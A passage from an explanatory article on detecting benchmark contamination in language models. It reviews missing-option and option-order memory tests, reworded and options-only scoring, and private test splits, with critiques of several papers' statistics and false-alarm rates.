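For some questions, a model could quite often guess the hidden option without remembering it. In the counting question from the first section, it could guess a hidden 23 from the pattern in 75, 76 and 22, or a hidden 75 because that is the natural mistake. The C-Eval question about the Lorenz curve is even easier, because any three of its four combinations determine the last.

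Deng and colleagues' filter should remove questions like these, but it can't remove every clue. A model trained on thousands of exams may be able to predict which wrong answers examiners tend to include. For the anatomy question, "cartilage" would be a reasonable guess even if the question wasn't in the model's training data.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) provides the missing comparison with unseen questions. The researchers generated new questions on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance, then ran the missing-option test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three models guessed far fewer options correctly on the new questions than on three existing benchmarks, one of which was the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro. They still guessed a small percentage of the new options, and the researchers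 suspect that patterns in some questions made those options predictable.

Models do guess, but guessing probably doesn't explain most of the matches on the older benchmarks. The comparison with freshly generated questions is imperfect, because their wrong options may be less predictable than the ones people write. A better control would be new questions written by the same kind of examiner, in the same subjects and format.

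### A 2026 test that includes a reasoning model

Reddy M and Karmakar ran the missing-option test on 513 MMLU questions and six models. Five of the models reproduced between 13.1% and 21.4% of the hidden options exactly. GPT-4o reproduced 15.6%, far below the rate Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-4. The two studies used different questions and possibly different prompts, so the lower rate does not show that GPT-4o memorized less than GPT-4.

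Reddy M and Karmakar relied mainly on looser measures. They counted a partial match if the model's text shared at least half its words with the hidden option. They also removed the longest word from each question and asked the model to restore it. They flagged 72.5% of questions on average by one measure or the other, and concluded that the models had memorised the vast majority of the sample.

That conclusion is too strong because it relies on a comparison with random guessing, which would almost never restore the right word. Language models are trained to predict words from context. For example, one MMLU question begins, "A plant grows in the opposite direction of the gravitational force." A model could easily restore the longest word, "gravitational", without having seen the question. Partial matches are also easy when the options share words, as in Moral Scenarios, where every option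 is a combination of "Wrong" and "Not wrong".

The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. It had no exact matches on either task but the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as memory spread across fragments of text, but a scoring fault seems more likely. If the program treated R1's reasoning as part of the answer, the text would never equal the hidden option but would often contain half its words. R1 also scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions in the same study, close to chance, which suggests that the program was not extracting its answers correctly. The result is therefore little evidence about memory in reasoning models.

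### Comparing the 24 orders of the options

Ni and colleagues' test looks for memory of the order of the options. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. For each order, the tester gives the model the question and its options and adds up the log-probabilities of the option tokens:

$$S(\pi) = \sum_{i=i^*}^{T} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here π is one of the 24 orders, *x* is the resulting text, *i*\* is the position of the first option token and *T* is the position of the last token. The test flags a question if the published order has the highest total of the 24.

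The tester needs the model's probabilities for text in the prompt, which many commercial services do not provide, so the test mostly suits downloadable models. It also takes a lot of computation, with about 338,000 calculations for MMLU's test split.

A model with no memory of the questions should not tend to rank the published order of the answer options above the others. If it ranked the orders at random, the published order would come first for one question in 24, or about 587 of MMLU's 14,079 test questions. The standard deviation would be about 24 questions, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a count of even 700.

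Ni and colleagues devised a second version of the test for cases where someone has shuffled the options in the benchmark or the training data. Any of the 24 orders can count as the remembered one, but only if the highest total stands well apart from the rest. They check this with an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the values at random points and measures how many splits it takes to separate each one from the others.

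### Natural orders weaken the baseline

Writers rarely put options in a random order. They list numbers from smallest to largest and dates from earliest to latest, and they put "none of the above" at the end. A model that has learned these habits will often give the published order the highest probability even if it has not seen the question. In the counting question, the published order is 75, 76, 22, 23. A model would probably rank that order and 22, 23, 75, 76 above the other 22 possible orders. The chance that the published order ranks first is then closer to one in two than one in 24.

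Ni and colleagues' validation experiment gives an idea of the size of this effect. They further trained Llama 2 7B on half of a set of 1,000 MMLU questions and checked which of the 1,000 the test flagged. Based on the precision and recall they report, the test also flagged 15% to 20% of the questions left out of that training. At that rate, the published order would come first for roughly 2,200 to 2,800 questions in the whole test split, instead of 587. Llama 2 may have already memorized some of these questions in pretraining, since Meta found that 10.9% of MMLU questions heavily matched its pretraining data.

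In the same experiment with CMMLU and Qwen2-7B, the test flagged only about 5% of the left-out questions, close to the one in 24 expected if CMMLU's options were in random order. Ni and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's makers may have shuffled them.

Answer options with a natural order can also cause false positives in the second version of the test. Ni and colleagues describe a C-Eval question about which of four meteor showers moonlight would disturb most in 2022. Qwen2-7B strongly preferred the nineteenth of the 24 possible orders, which they treat as a sign of leakage. If they numbered the orders in the standard way, as another of their examples suggests, the nineteenth is Quadrantids, Perseids, Geminids, Eta Aquariids. The first three are the year's best-known strong showers, in calendar order, and astronomy articles often list them that way. The model may have learned the order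 from those articles instead of from the question.

The same problem affects a related test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. Some of MMLU's subject files gave significant results even for GPT-2, which OpenAI released before MMLU existed, or for BioMedLM, a biomedical model. The researchers suspected that the questions in those files had a natural order, and left the files out when they tested other models.

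### Results for 35 models

Ni and colleagues tested 35 open models and ranked them by the second version of the test.

| Benchmark | Highest flag rates | Lowest flag rates |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen2-72B, Qwen1.5-110B, Yi-34B, Yi1.5-9B, Yi1.5-6B | GLM4-9B, MiniCPM3-4B |
| C-Eval | Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen2-72B, Qwen1.5-32B, Qwen1.5-14B, Qwen2-7B | GLM4-9B, MiniCPM3-4B |
| CMMLU | Models in the Qwen family | GLM4-9B, MiniCPM3-4B |

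(The models with the highest rates are in order. The two with the lowest are not.)

The models had similar rates on MMLU. This is weak evidence that they all memorised the test, because answer options with a natural order would raise every model's rate similarly. Ni and colleagues nevertheless call the leakage of MMLU a serious concern.

On CMMLU, the published order came first for only about 4% of questions in nearly every model, the rate expected by chance. This is fairly good evidence that the models had not memorised the published CMMLU file. The second version of the test flagged more questions, and flagged the most in the Qwen models, but it also raises many false alarms. In the validation experiment, it flagged 16% of the CMMLU questions left out of training after one pass and 22% after ten.

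The clearest positive result comes from a fourth benchmark, a Chinese medical exam collection called CMB. The first version of the test flagged 42% of CMB questions for Qwen2-72B. Each question has five options, which can be ordered 120 ways, so random choice would flag less than 1%. Ni and colleagues describe the Qwen models' rates as almost ten times those of the other models. Natural option orders can't easily explain such a large gap, because the other models were tested on the same questions in the same orders.

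Larger models generally had higher flag rates. Ni and colleagues suggest that larger models train on more data and remember it better. They may also be better at recognising natural orders, so size alone could produce part of the trend.

### How accurate the detectors are

In the validation experiment, the first version worked well after ten passes of training, flagging 97% of the MMLU questions Llama 2 had trained on and every CMMLU question Qwen2 had trained on. After a single pass, the figures were 62% and 26%. The second version could not detect a single pass on CMMLU, where it flagged 15% of the questions Qwen2 had trained on and 16% of those it hadn't.

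In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025), Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues ran a larger comparison with four models on MMLU and HellaSwag. For each model and benchmark, they chose 600 questions that the model answered incorrectly and predicted unusually poorly, so it was less likely to have seen them before. They trained the model on 300 of them for ten passes, then tried several detectors on all 600.

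Besides the option-order test, the researchers used one in which the model writes the four options itself. It receives the question and any earlier options each time, then writes the next one. The test flags the question if at least one of the four closely matches the original.

| Benchmark and model | Option order: trained | Option order: left out | Option writing: trained | Option writing: left out |
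|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 87 | 24 | 99 | 25 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B | 88 | 36 | 98 | 41 |
| MMLU, Gemma 7B | 99 | 34 | 100 | 41 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 36 | 100 | 37 |
| HellaSwag, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 72 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| HellaSwag, Qwen2.5 7B | 67 | 5 | 92 | 0 |
| HellaSwag, Gemma 7B | 97 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

(Percentage of questions flagged, calculated from the paper's precision and recall.)

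Both detectors found nearly all the MMLU questions used in training but also flagged between a quarter and two fifths of those that were not. They raised far fewer false alarms on HellaSwag. Its options are alternative endings to a passage, usually full sentences, so a model is unlikely to reproduce them by chance. The options also have no obvious order, and the option-order test's false-alarm rate of 5% is close to the one in 24 expected by chance.

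Hidayat and colleagues give each detector an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Most of the MMLU scores are above 80%, but a detector that flagged every question would score 67% when half the questions are contaminated.

For their main result, Hidayat and colleagues applied the option-writing test to all of MMLU, and it flagged 39.1% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 37.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the simulation, the same test flagged 41% and 37% of the questions those models had *not* trained on, so the results for the full benchmark could be almost entirely false alarms. However, the simulation may have raised the false-alarm rates, because ten passes over MMLU questions may have taught the models the style of its options. Some of the questions flagged in the full benchmark could therefore be ones the models had memorised. Either way, 39.1% is not a reasonable estimate of how much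 of MMLU Qwen2.5-7B had memorised.

### Disagreement between detectors

*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) compares five detectors. The first is based on the quiz that Golchin and Surdeanu (2025) describe, in which a model picks the original question from versions with a few words changed. The second prompts the model for the next question in the benchmark file, and the third gives it the start of a question and checks whether it can write the rest. The fourth is the question-order test described above. The fifth, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the least expected tokens in a text, because a text the model has seen should contain fewer tokens that it finds very unlikely.

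Samuel and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the MMLU test questions for three passes, replacing the original answers with worked solutions that a model had written.

| Detector | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 70B, before | Llama 2 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the original wording (%) | 68 | 29 | 47 | 29 | 33 |
| Picks the next question (%) | 24 | 21 | 23 | 26 | 24 |
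| Completes the question (*p*-value) | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Prefers the published question order (*p*-value) | – | – | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Min-K% | – | – | 8.83 | 7.40 | 5.46 |

(All results are for MMLU. Guessing gets about 25% in the first two rows. A small *p*-value suggests contamination.)

The wording quiz suggests that GPT-4 had seen MMLU, but the next two tests do not. As Samuel and colleagues point out, swapping in synonyms often makes a sentence less natural, so a model can pick the original because it reads better, even if it has never seen the question. Across all the models and benchmarks in the study, the strongest correlation between any two detectors was only 0.32.

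None of the five tests clearly detected the fine-tuning. The score on the wording quiz rose by four points, which is within chance for 100 questions. Min-K% fell from 7.40 to 5.46 in the table by Samuel and colleagues. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the table probably leaves out the minus signs, in which case the fall means that the text had become more predictable. Samuel and colleagues call the fall surprising because they expected a rise. Min-K% also fell by about the same proportion for three test sets that the model had not been trained on, so it could not distinguish them from the contaminated one.

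Not all the detectors had a fair test. Samuel and colleagues ran the completion test on only ten questions and the question-order test on 100. Training for three passes on rewritten answers may also have left little exact wording in the models to detect. Still, developers commonly fine-tune models on questions with rewritten answers, so the detectors' failure is relevant to real contamination.

### Interpreting a positive or negative result

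A flag on a single MMLU question is weak evidence that a model has memorised it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the option-order test flags 98% of memorised questions and 36% of the rest. If a model had memorised 10% of MMLU, a detector with these rates would flag about 42% of the questions, and fewer than a quarter of those flags would be correct.

A high rate across a whole benchmark is better evidence, provided that similar models have much lower rates on the same questions, as they did on CMB, or that the same model has a much lower rate on new questions of the same kind. Long exact copies, like the MMLU questions that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out, are stronger evidence still and need less comparison, because guessing can't plausibly explain them.

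Even a convincing positive result on the missing-option or option-order test does not show that memory raised the model's score, because neither test checks whether the model has learned which option is correct. C-Eval's test file, for example, contains no answers, so a model that had memorised it could recognise every question without having seen the answers.

Hidayat and colleagues' attempt to clean MMLU shows how uncertain the effect on scores can be. GPT-4o's score fell from 85.1% to 81.7% when they removed the questions that at least one model had been flagged on and had answered correctly, but rose to 87.2% when they removed all the flagged questions. The first method removes correct answers, which lowers a score whether or not the model had memorised them.

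A negative result is evidence against heavy, exact memorisation. The validation experiment suggests that if a model had trained on the whole CMMLU file even once at the end of its training, the published order would have come first for about a quarter of the questions instead of 4%. But if the model had seen only a tenth of the file, the rate would have risen by only about two points, which is easy to miss without an exact baseline.

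None of these tests can rule out contamination in other forms. A model trained on Chinese translations of MMLU, as in Yao and colleagues' experiments, may answer many of the questions correctly without being able to reproduce the English wording of any wrong option. The tests can also miss training on questions with rewritten stems or new wrong options.

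## Scores when questions are reworded, reordered or removed

Memory probes can suggest that a model has seen a test, but they don't measure how much this raised its score. To find out, a tester can change the questions without changing the correct answers and see whether the score falls. For example, they could reword the counting question from the first section as "How many whole numbers are there from 25 to 100, counting both ends?" or list its options in a different order. A model that can count will still choose 76, while one that has only memorised the original text and the letter B may not.

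If the change removed all the benefit of memory and had no other effect, the score would fall by *cm*(1 − *a*), which is the gain from a leak according to the first section's formula. The actual fall may be smaller, because memory can still help a model when questions are reworded. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on fully reworded MMLU questions, it scored 85.9% on the originals. A model that scores as well on reworded questions as on the originals may therefore still have memorised the test.

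The fall may also be larger, because the new wording may be harder or wrong. Suppose a share *f* of the rewrites lose something essential, so that the model can only guess. A model that scored *s* on the original questions then loses

$$f\,(s - 0.25)$$

If one in ten rewritten questions is faulty and models can only guess at those from four options, a model that scored 85% loses 6 points and a model that scored 45% loses 2. The stronger model's larger loss is easy to mistake for a sign that it had memorised more.

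Language models usually do the rewriting, and they make mistakes. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) asked three models to correct badly written questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Between 56% and 68% of the corrected questions had a new writing error. Many such errors are minor, but bad writing seems to lower scores. Ten models averaged 77% on MMLU questions with at least two writing errors and 83% on the others.

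Reordering the options is safer than rewording the question, since it leaves the wording alone. But some models favour particular positions, such as the first option, so their scores can change when the correct answers move.

### Successive Chinese models on M3KE

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested three successive versions of ChatGLM and three other Chinese chat models of similar size on the Chinese exam benchmark M3KE. In separate runs, they removed the questions, shuffled the options, and had GPT-4 reword the questions.

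| Model | Original | Options shuffled | Question reworded | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM1-6B | 31.8 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 27.4 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 48.3 | 47.9 | 37.7 | 27.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 50.6 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 27.1 |
| InternLM-7B | 53.7 | 50.7 | 40.9 | 27.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 54.0 | 50.3 | 39.1 | 28.1 |

(Percentage correct, as a simple average of the paper's four subject groups.)

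Shuffling the answer options lowered the models' scores by 0.4 to 6 points, so the models were mostly not relying on memorised letters. Rewording the questions lowered every model's score by more than 10 points, except ChatGLM1's. The drops were largest in the social sciences, at 12 to 26 points, and smallest in the natural sciences, at 7 to 14.

These scores could have fallen because the models had memorised the original wording, or because GPT-4 rewrote the questions poorly. ChatGLM2, ChatGLM3, InternLM and Qwen each lost between 45% and 56% of their margin over the 25% expected from guessing. If GPT-4 had made about half the questions unanswerable, or much harder, all four would have lost about that much whether or not they had memorised anything. Baichuan2 lost more, about 82%. It may have depended more on the original wording, or it may be less robust, since it also lost the most from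 shuffling.

ChatGLM1 came out before M3KE, and the other two versions came out after it. ChatGLM2 beat ChatGLM1 by 16.5 points on the original questions but by only 6.3 on the reworded ones. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could badly reworded questions, because ChatGLM1 already scored close to chance and its score had little room to fall.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned ChatGLM1 on M3KE, and it still mostly scored below the later versions. But ChatGLM1 probably memorized few of the questions, since training on test questions took Llama 2 7B to 96.3% on MMLU in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the later versions improved without contamination.

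### Six models on reworded MMLU questions

Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One version paraphrased the question, and the other replaced names with descriptions, so "the Treaty of Versailles" might become "the 1919 treaty that ended the war with Germany".

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
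| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |

(Percentage correct.)

Scores fell the most for Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B, and Reddy M and Karmakar call Qwen's result the clearest sign of reliance on surface patterns. But these two models had the highest original scores, so faulty rewrites would also have lowered their scores the most. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is of little use because its answers were probably scored incorrectly.

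GPT-4o appears almost unaffected when names are replaced, but its original score may be wrong. The results by model and by subject cover the same tests, yet the average fall is 7.0 points by model and 11.5 by subject. The other scores in the table above correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 96. The original scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do not, but they match 10 and 9 correct answers out of 17. For the two averages to agree, those two scores would have to average about 69% instead of 56%, and GPT-4o may then have lost about as much as the other models.

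| Subject | Original | Names replaced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Law | 63.5 | 43.7 | −19.8 |
| Moral Scenarios | 61.5 | 41.6 | −19.8 |
| College Computer Science | 67.7 | 54.1 | −13.5 |
| High School Biology | 79.2 | 70.8 | −8.3 |
| High School Mathematics | 41.6 | 36.5 | −5.1 |
| High School US History | 82.3 | 80.2 | −2.1 |

(Average percentage for the six models. Some changes differ slightly from the rounded scores.)

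With about 16 questions per subject, a fall of 19.8 points means each model answered about three fewer questions correctly. A few bad rewrites could cause this, and questions in these two subjects are easy to spoil by rewording. The answer to a law question can depend on an exact term, and rewording a description of someone's behaviour can make it sound better or worse.

Reddy M and Karmakar argue that scores in law and ethics fell furthest because questions in those subjects are the most contaminated. Their web search does not support this, since none of the six subjects is among the 15 in which they found the highest contamination rates. They instead use rates for related subjects, such as Philosophy for ethics and Professional Accounting for law.

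### Twelve models answering from rewritten notes

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for scores that rise when noise is added to the questions, which should lower them. They used each model both as a "router", which received the question and wrote a version of it, and as a "worker", which answered using only what routers passed on. In the clean condition, one router passed on the question as completely as it could. In the noisy conditions, one to nine routers each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the worker received all their versions together.

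Song and colleagues argue that a model with no memory of the questions should score no higher in the noisy conditions than in the clean one. Yet across 12 models, noisy scores were higher in 62 of 108 comparisons. With eight routers, they were higher for ten of the 12 models. The researchers suggest that the fragments together reactivated memories of the benchmark.

A simpler explanation is that several damaged copies can contain more information than one. If one router deletes a date and another deletes a name, the worker can recover both by comparing their versions. Song and colleagues allow for this in their mathematics:

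$$\mathbb{E}[G_m] \le \varepsilon_m$$

*G* is the gain over the clean score with *m* routers, and ε is the most that the routers could add by supplying what the others leave out. The paper assumes that ε is small because the clean router passes on nearly everything, but it does not measure ε. It could have done so by running the experiment on newly written questions. If the noisy scores were also higher on those, memory could not be the reason.

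Some clean scores were so low that something else must have gone wrong. Qwen3.5-35B scored 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Qwen3.5-122B scored 39% in the clean condition, 0% with three to seven routers and 54% with eight. A guesser would almost never get all 100 questions wrong, so the model probably failed to return its answers in a readable form. If so, the rise to 54% may show only that it started returning readable answers.

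With eight routers, Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 42% to 55%, with 17 answers changing from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but either memory or gap-filling could explain it. Song and colleagues do not name the benchmark or give results by subject, so readers cannot check whether the gains were larger in subjects where more questions had leaked.

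### Replacing the correct option with "none of the others"

A tester can also replace the correct answer with "none of the others". The options for the counting question would then be 75, "none of the others", 22 and 23. A model that can count will get 76 and choose the new option because 76 is missing, but one that has memorised "76" will have no option to match. The tester should also shuffle the options, because otherwise a model that has memorised the letter B will still be right.

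Removing the correct option eliminates the benefit of memorised answer text more thoroughly than rewording does, but it also changes the task. A model that could previously recognise the best option while unsure about the rest now has to be confident enough to reject all three remaining options. Some questions also no longer have a clear answer. If a law question asks for the defendant's best argument and that option is removed, the next best arguably becomes correct.

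A model may also be biased against choosing "none of the others" if the phrase was usually wrong in the exams it trained on. A fall in the score can therefore reflect the loss of a memorised answer, difficulty ruling out the other options, or this bias. Testers could estimate the bias by making the same change to new questions that the model can't have memorised. The writing rules that Balepur and colleagues take from education research advise against "none of the above" because it can mislead people, but they note that other researchers use it deliberately to test whether a model will decline to pick a bad answer.

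### Answering from the options alone

Removing the question avoids the problem of faulty rewrites. A model that sees only the four options should score about 25%, unless it remembers which one is correct or can work it out from the options.

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, ran this test on six benchmarks with 17 open base models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. For C-Eval, they used questions with public answers. They left out chat models, which may have learned to reject a prompt that contains no question. Such rejections may explain why the chat models Liu and colleagues tested scored only 25% to 28% from the options alone.

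Most of the base models did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and Qwen2-72B did so by a large margin on all three exam benchmarks. This margin is a better measure than the comparison Cao and colleagues stress, that almost all the models reached more than half their normal MMLU score. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because Llama 2 7B normally scored 42.6% and could reach more than half of that by guessing.

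| Qwen2-72B | MMLU | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 82.7 | – | 87.5 |
| Options only | 48.8 | 53.2 | 43.9 |
| Options only, wrong options replaced | 35.3 | 32.5 | 30.7 |

(Percentage correct. The first row is calculated from the paper's later results.)

When given only the answer options, MiniCPM3-4B scored higher on CMMLU than Llama-3-70B, which is about 17 times its size. With the questions included, MiniCPM3-4B scored lower, at 72.2% against 82.5%. It may have memorised more of CMMLU, or it may be better at guessing from Chinese exam options, since the Llama 3 models did markedly worse on the Chinese benchmarks than on the English ones. MiniCPM3-4B had one of the lowest flag rates on CMMLU in Ni and colleagues' option-order test, which is some evidence that it had not memorised the published file.

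Llama-3-70B's 82.5% also looks too high. It is 34 points above Llama-3-8B's score, but the two models are only 14 points apart on MMLU. If the figure is wrong, MiniCPM3-4B's result is less surprising.

### How Cao and colleagues divide the effect

Cao and colleagues considered three reasons why a model might choose the correct answer without the question. One is selection bias, a tendency to choose certain positions that happens to match the answer key. They shuffled the options and found no significant change on any benchmark, so position explains almost none of the models' success. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average score moved only from 38.37% to 38.19%.

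Another possible cause is answer popularity, meaning that the model would favour the correct answer whatever the other options were. To test this, Cao and colleagues kept each correct answer and replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. Qwen2-72B kept about 43% of its margin over chance on MMLU, 27% on C-Eval and 30% on CMMLU. They conclude that popularity plays some part, but attribute most of the effect to the remaining cause, contamination, in which the model has memorised the original set of four options and which one is correct.

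But replacing the wrong options also removes clues to the question. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a list containing foam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can. It could no longer infer this if the wrong options were taken at random from other questions.

Balepur and colleagues had strong models answer questions from the options alone and guess the missing question. On TruthfulQA, the models answered about 83% of the questions correctly, but only 6% without also guessing the question correctly. On MMLU, they answered 12% correctly without guessing the question. A correct guess does not rule out memorisation, because a model that had memorised an item could also recall its question.

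Cao and colleagues' best evidence for contamination comes from deliberately training models on part of a benchmark. They trained Llama 3 8B on 15 CMMLU subjects and Llama 2 7B on 15 MMLU subjects, then compared each model's results on those subjects with its results on 15 others from the same benchmark.

| Options-only score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, subjects used in training | 33.3 | 62.9 |
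| CMMLU, other subjects | 32.0 | 34.4 |
| MMLU, subjects used in training | 30.8 | 63.1 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 27.7 | 36.5 |

Most of the gain was confined to the questions used in training, whereas learning general habits of exam writing should have helped on the other subjects as well. In a further experiment, options-only scores rose steadily with the number of test questions in the training data (correlations of 0.94 on MMLU and 0.99 on CMMLU). Contamination can therefore produce high options-only scores, but the experiment does not show that it produced Qwen2-72B's high score, because a larger model may be much better than the two small ones at inferring the question from the options.

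### Removing questions that models can guess

Cao and colleagues turned the test into a detector. It shows the model only a question's options, shuffled four times, and flags the question if the model picks the correct answer at least twice. In their trial, the detector had to separate 5,000 HellaSwag questions that Llama 2 7B had trained on from 5,000 MMLU questions that the researchers treated as clean. It flagged 85% of the HellaSwag questions but also about 26% of the MMLU ones, the same rate that random guessing would produce. The trial also compared two different benchmarks, so some of the detector's success may come from differences between them.

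They then used the detector to remove questions from the benchmarks. Every model's score fell on the remaining questions, by 12 to 19 points on MMLU and by 5 to 29 on CMMLU. C-Eval had too few questions left for a result. Apparently a flag from any of the 17 models was enough to remove a question. If the models guessed independently, 99.4% of the questions would be flagged by at least one of them by chance. Real models make similar guesses, so fewer questions would be removed this way.

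The detector removes questions on which models chose correctly, whether from memory, by inference or by luck, so the remaining questions are likely to be harder. The lower scores therefore do not measure how much contamination had inflated the original scores.

### What high scores show about leakage

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 158 benchmarks using scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The index combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room it leaves for improvement and how many capable models' reports include it. MMLU ranks 126th and C-Eval 143rd.

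The measure of room for improvement depends mainly on the average score:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \theta_i s_i}{\sum_i \theta_i}$$

Here *s* is each model's score as a fraction and θ is its ability, estimated from its results on other benchmarks. A fifth of the final figure comes from a projection of scores 30 days ahead. C-Eval gets 0.0935, which means the models average roughly 91%. Zhu and colleagues write that this "indicates significant training data leakage" and that C-Eval has become a memorisation check.

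That conclusion does not follow, because the calculation does not distinguish a model that memorised the answers from one that learned the subjects. By the first section's formula, a model could score 92% with a true accuracy of 92% and no leak, with a true accuracy of 84% after memorising half the test, or with a true accuracy of 60% after memorising four fifths of it.

Zhu and colleagues explain saturation differently for the telecom part of Tau2-bench, which tests models on customer-service tasks. Its index value is 0.1108, close to C-Eval's, but they suggest that models have mastered the procedures. Either explanation could be right for either benchmark, and choosing between them takes evidence from outside the index. Li and colleagues provide some evidence for C-Eval, where Yi 6B did much better on the questions they found online with answers.

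Zhu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that technical reports often omit details of contamination controls and the split used, which matters especially for C-Eval. They add that the index cannot replace detailed studies of individual benchmarks.

A high score would be evidence of leakage by itself if it were higher than a model could reach without having seen the test. An estimated 2% of CMMLU's questions are faulty, so a model that answered every question correctly would score about 98%. A score of 99.5% would suggest that the model had learned the errors in the answer key. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 90.8%, well below the 98% ceiling.

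Leakage may not show in rankings below that ceiling either. The ten models in Balepur and colleagues' study averaged 85% on MMLU questions that a search found online and 75% on the others. Removing the online questions from all 12 benchmarks in the study did not change the models' overall ranking. The online questions may have been easier, or all ten models may have benefited from training on them.

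Separating leakage from real improvement requires a comparison with unseen questions on the same subjects and of equal difficulty. MMLU-CF, a rebuilt version of MMLU, was an attempt to provide such questions. The difficulty must match because a harder test would lower scores even for a model that had memorized nothing.

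## Keeping part of the test private

Benchmark makers can prepare a check for contamination from the start by dividing a large set of questions at random, publishing one part as a validation set and keeping the other secret as the test set. To get a score on the secret part, a developer has to give the holders of the test either the model or a way to query it. The random division makes the two parts about equally hard, so a model trained on neither should score about the same on both. If a later model does much better on the public part, it was probably trained on those questions.

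Benchmark makers vary in how much they withhold. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) has separate categories for benchmarks that are fully public, public without their answers, open only to researchers, and closed. C-Eval keeps only its test answers private, so developers can still train a model on the questions. Some other makers draw new questions from a private bank for each round of testing.

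### How large the gap must be

Even without contamination, a model will rarely get exactly the same score on both parts. If it scores *s* on each, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{public}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{private}}}\right)}$$

where the two *n*s are the numbers of questions. About 95% of the time, chance alone produces a gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors.

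MMLU-CF, for example, has 10,000 questions in each of its public and private parts, and GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it. At that score, the standard error of the gap between the two parts is 0.62 points. Chance alone would therefore rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.2 points, though it could produce much larger gaps on smaller tests.

| Questions in each part | Model scoring 70% | Model scoring 90% |
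|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

(Gap in percentage points that chance alone exceeds about one time in 20.)

The number of questions in the smaller part limits how small a gap the comparison can detect. With 10,000 public questions but only 500 private ones, the gap between the two scores of a model scoring about 70% would still have to be about 4.1 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

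Under the first section's formula, a leak adds *cm*(1 − *a*) to the public score. GPT-4o would need to have memorised about 4.6% of the public questions to produce a gap of 1.2 points, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% would need to have memorised about 8%. With 500 questions in each part, a model with a true accuracy of 70% could memorise nearly a fifth of the public questions before the gap became noticeable.

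These thresholds apply to one model at a time, and a tester who checks 50 models should expect two or three to cross them by chance. More elaborate statistics can sometimes help. The US standards agency, NIST, used results from 22 frontier models to show that generalised linear mixed models often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques.

### How Zhao and colleagues built MMLU-CF

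In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to replace MMLU with a test free of contamination. They searched more than 200 billion web pages and extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions with answers from over 3,000 website domains. They do not disclose the sources or the extraction rules, to keep anyone from repeating the collection.

Zhao and colleagues then removed duplicates, questions in other languages, questions with fewer than four options or no usable answer, and questions shorter than 10 or longer than 512 characters. That left 1.66 million questions. GPT-4o rated their difficulty from 0 to 9, and the team sampled 50,000 with ratings centred on 6. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude then scored each question from 1 to 5 for clarity, factual accuracy and whether the correct answer was among the options. Questions with an average above 4 could enter the benchmark. GPT-4o also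 looked for test and validation questions with the same meaning, because a leaked public question would raise the private score if the private part contained a duplicate.

The originals were still on the web, so Zhao and colleagues changed the questions by three rules:

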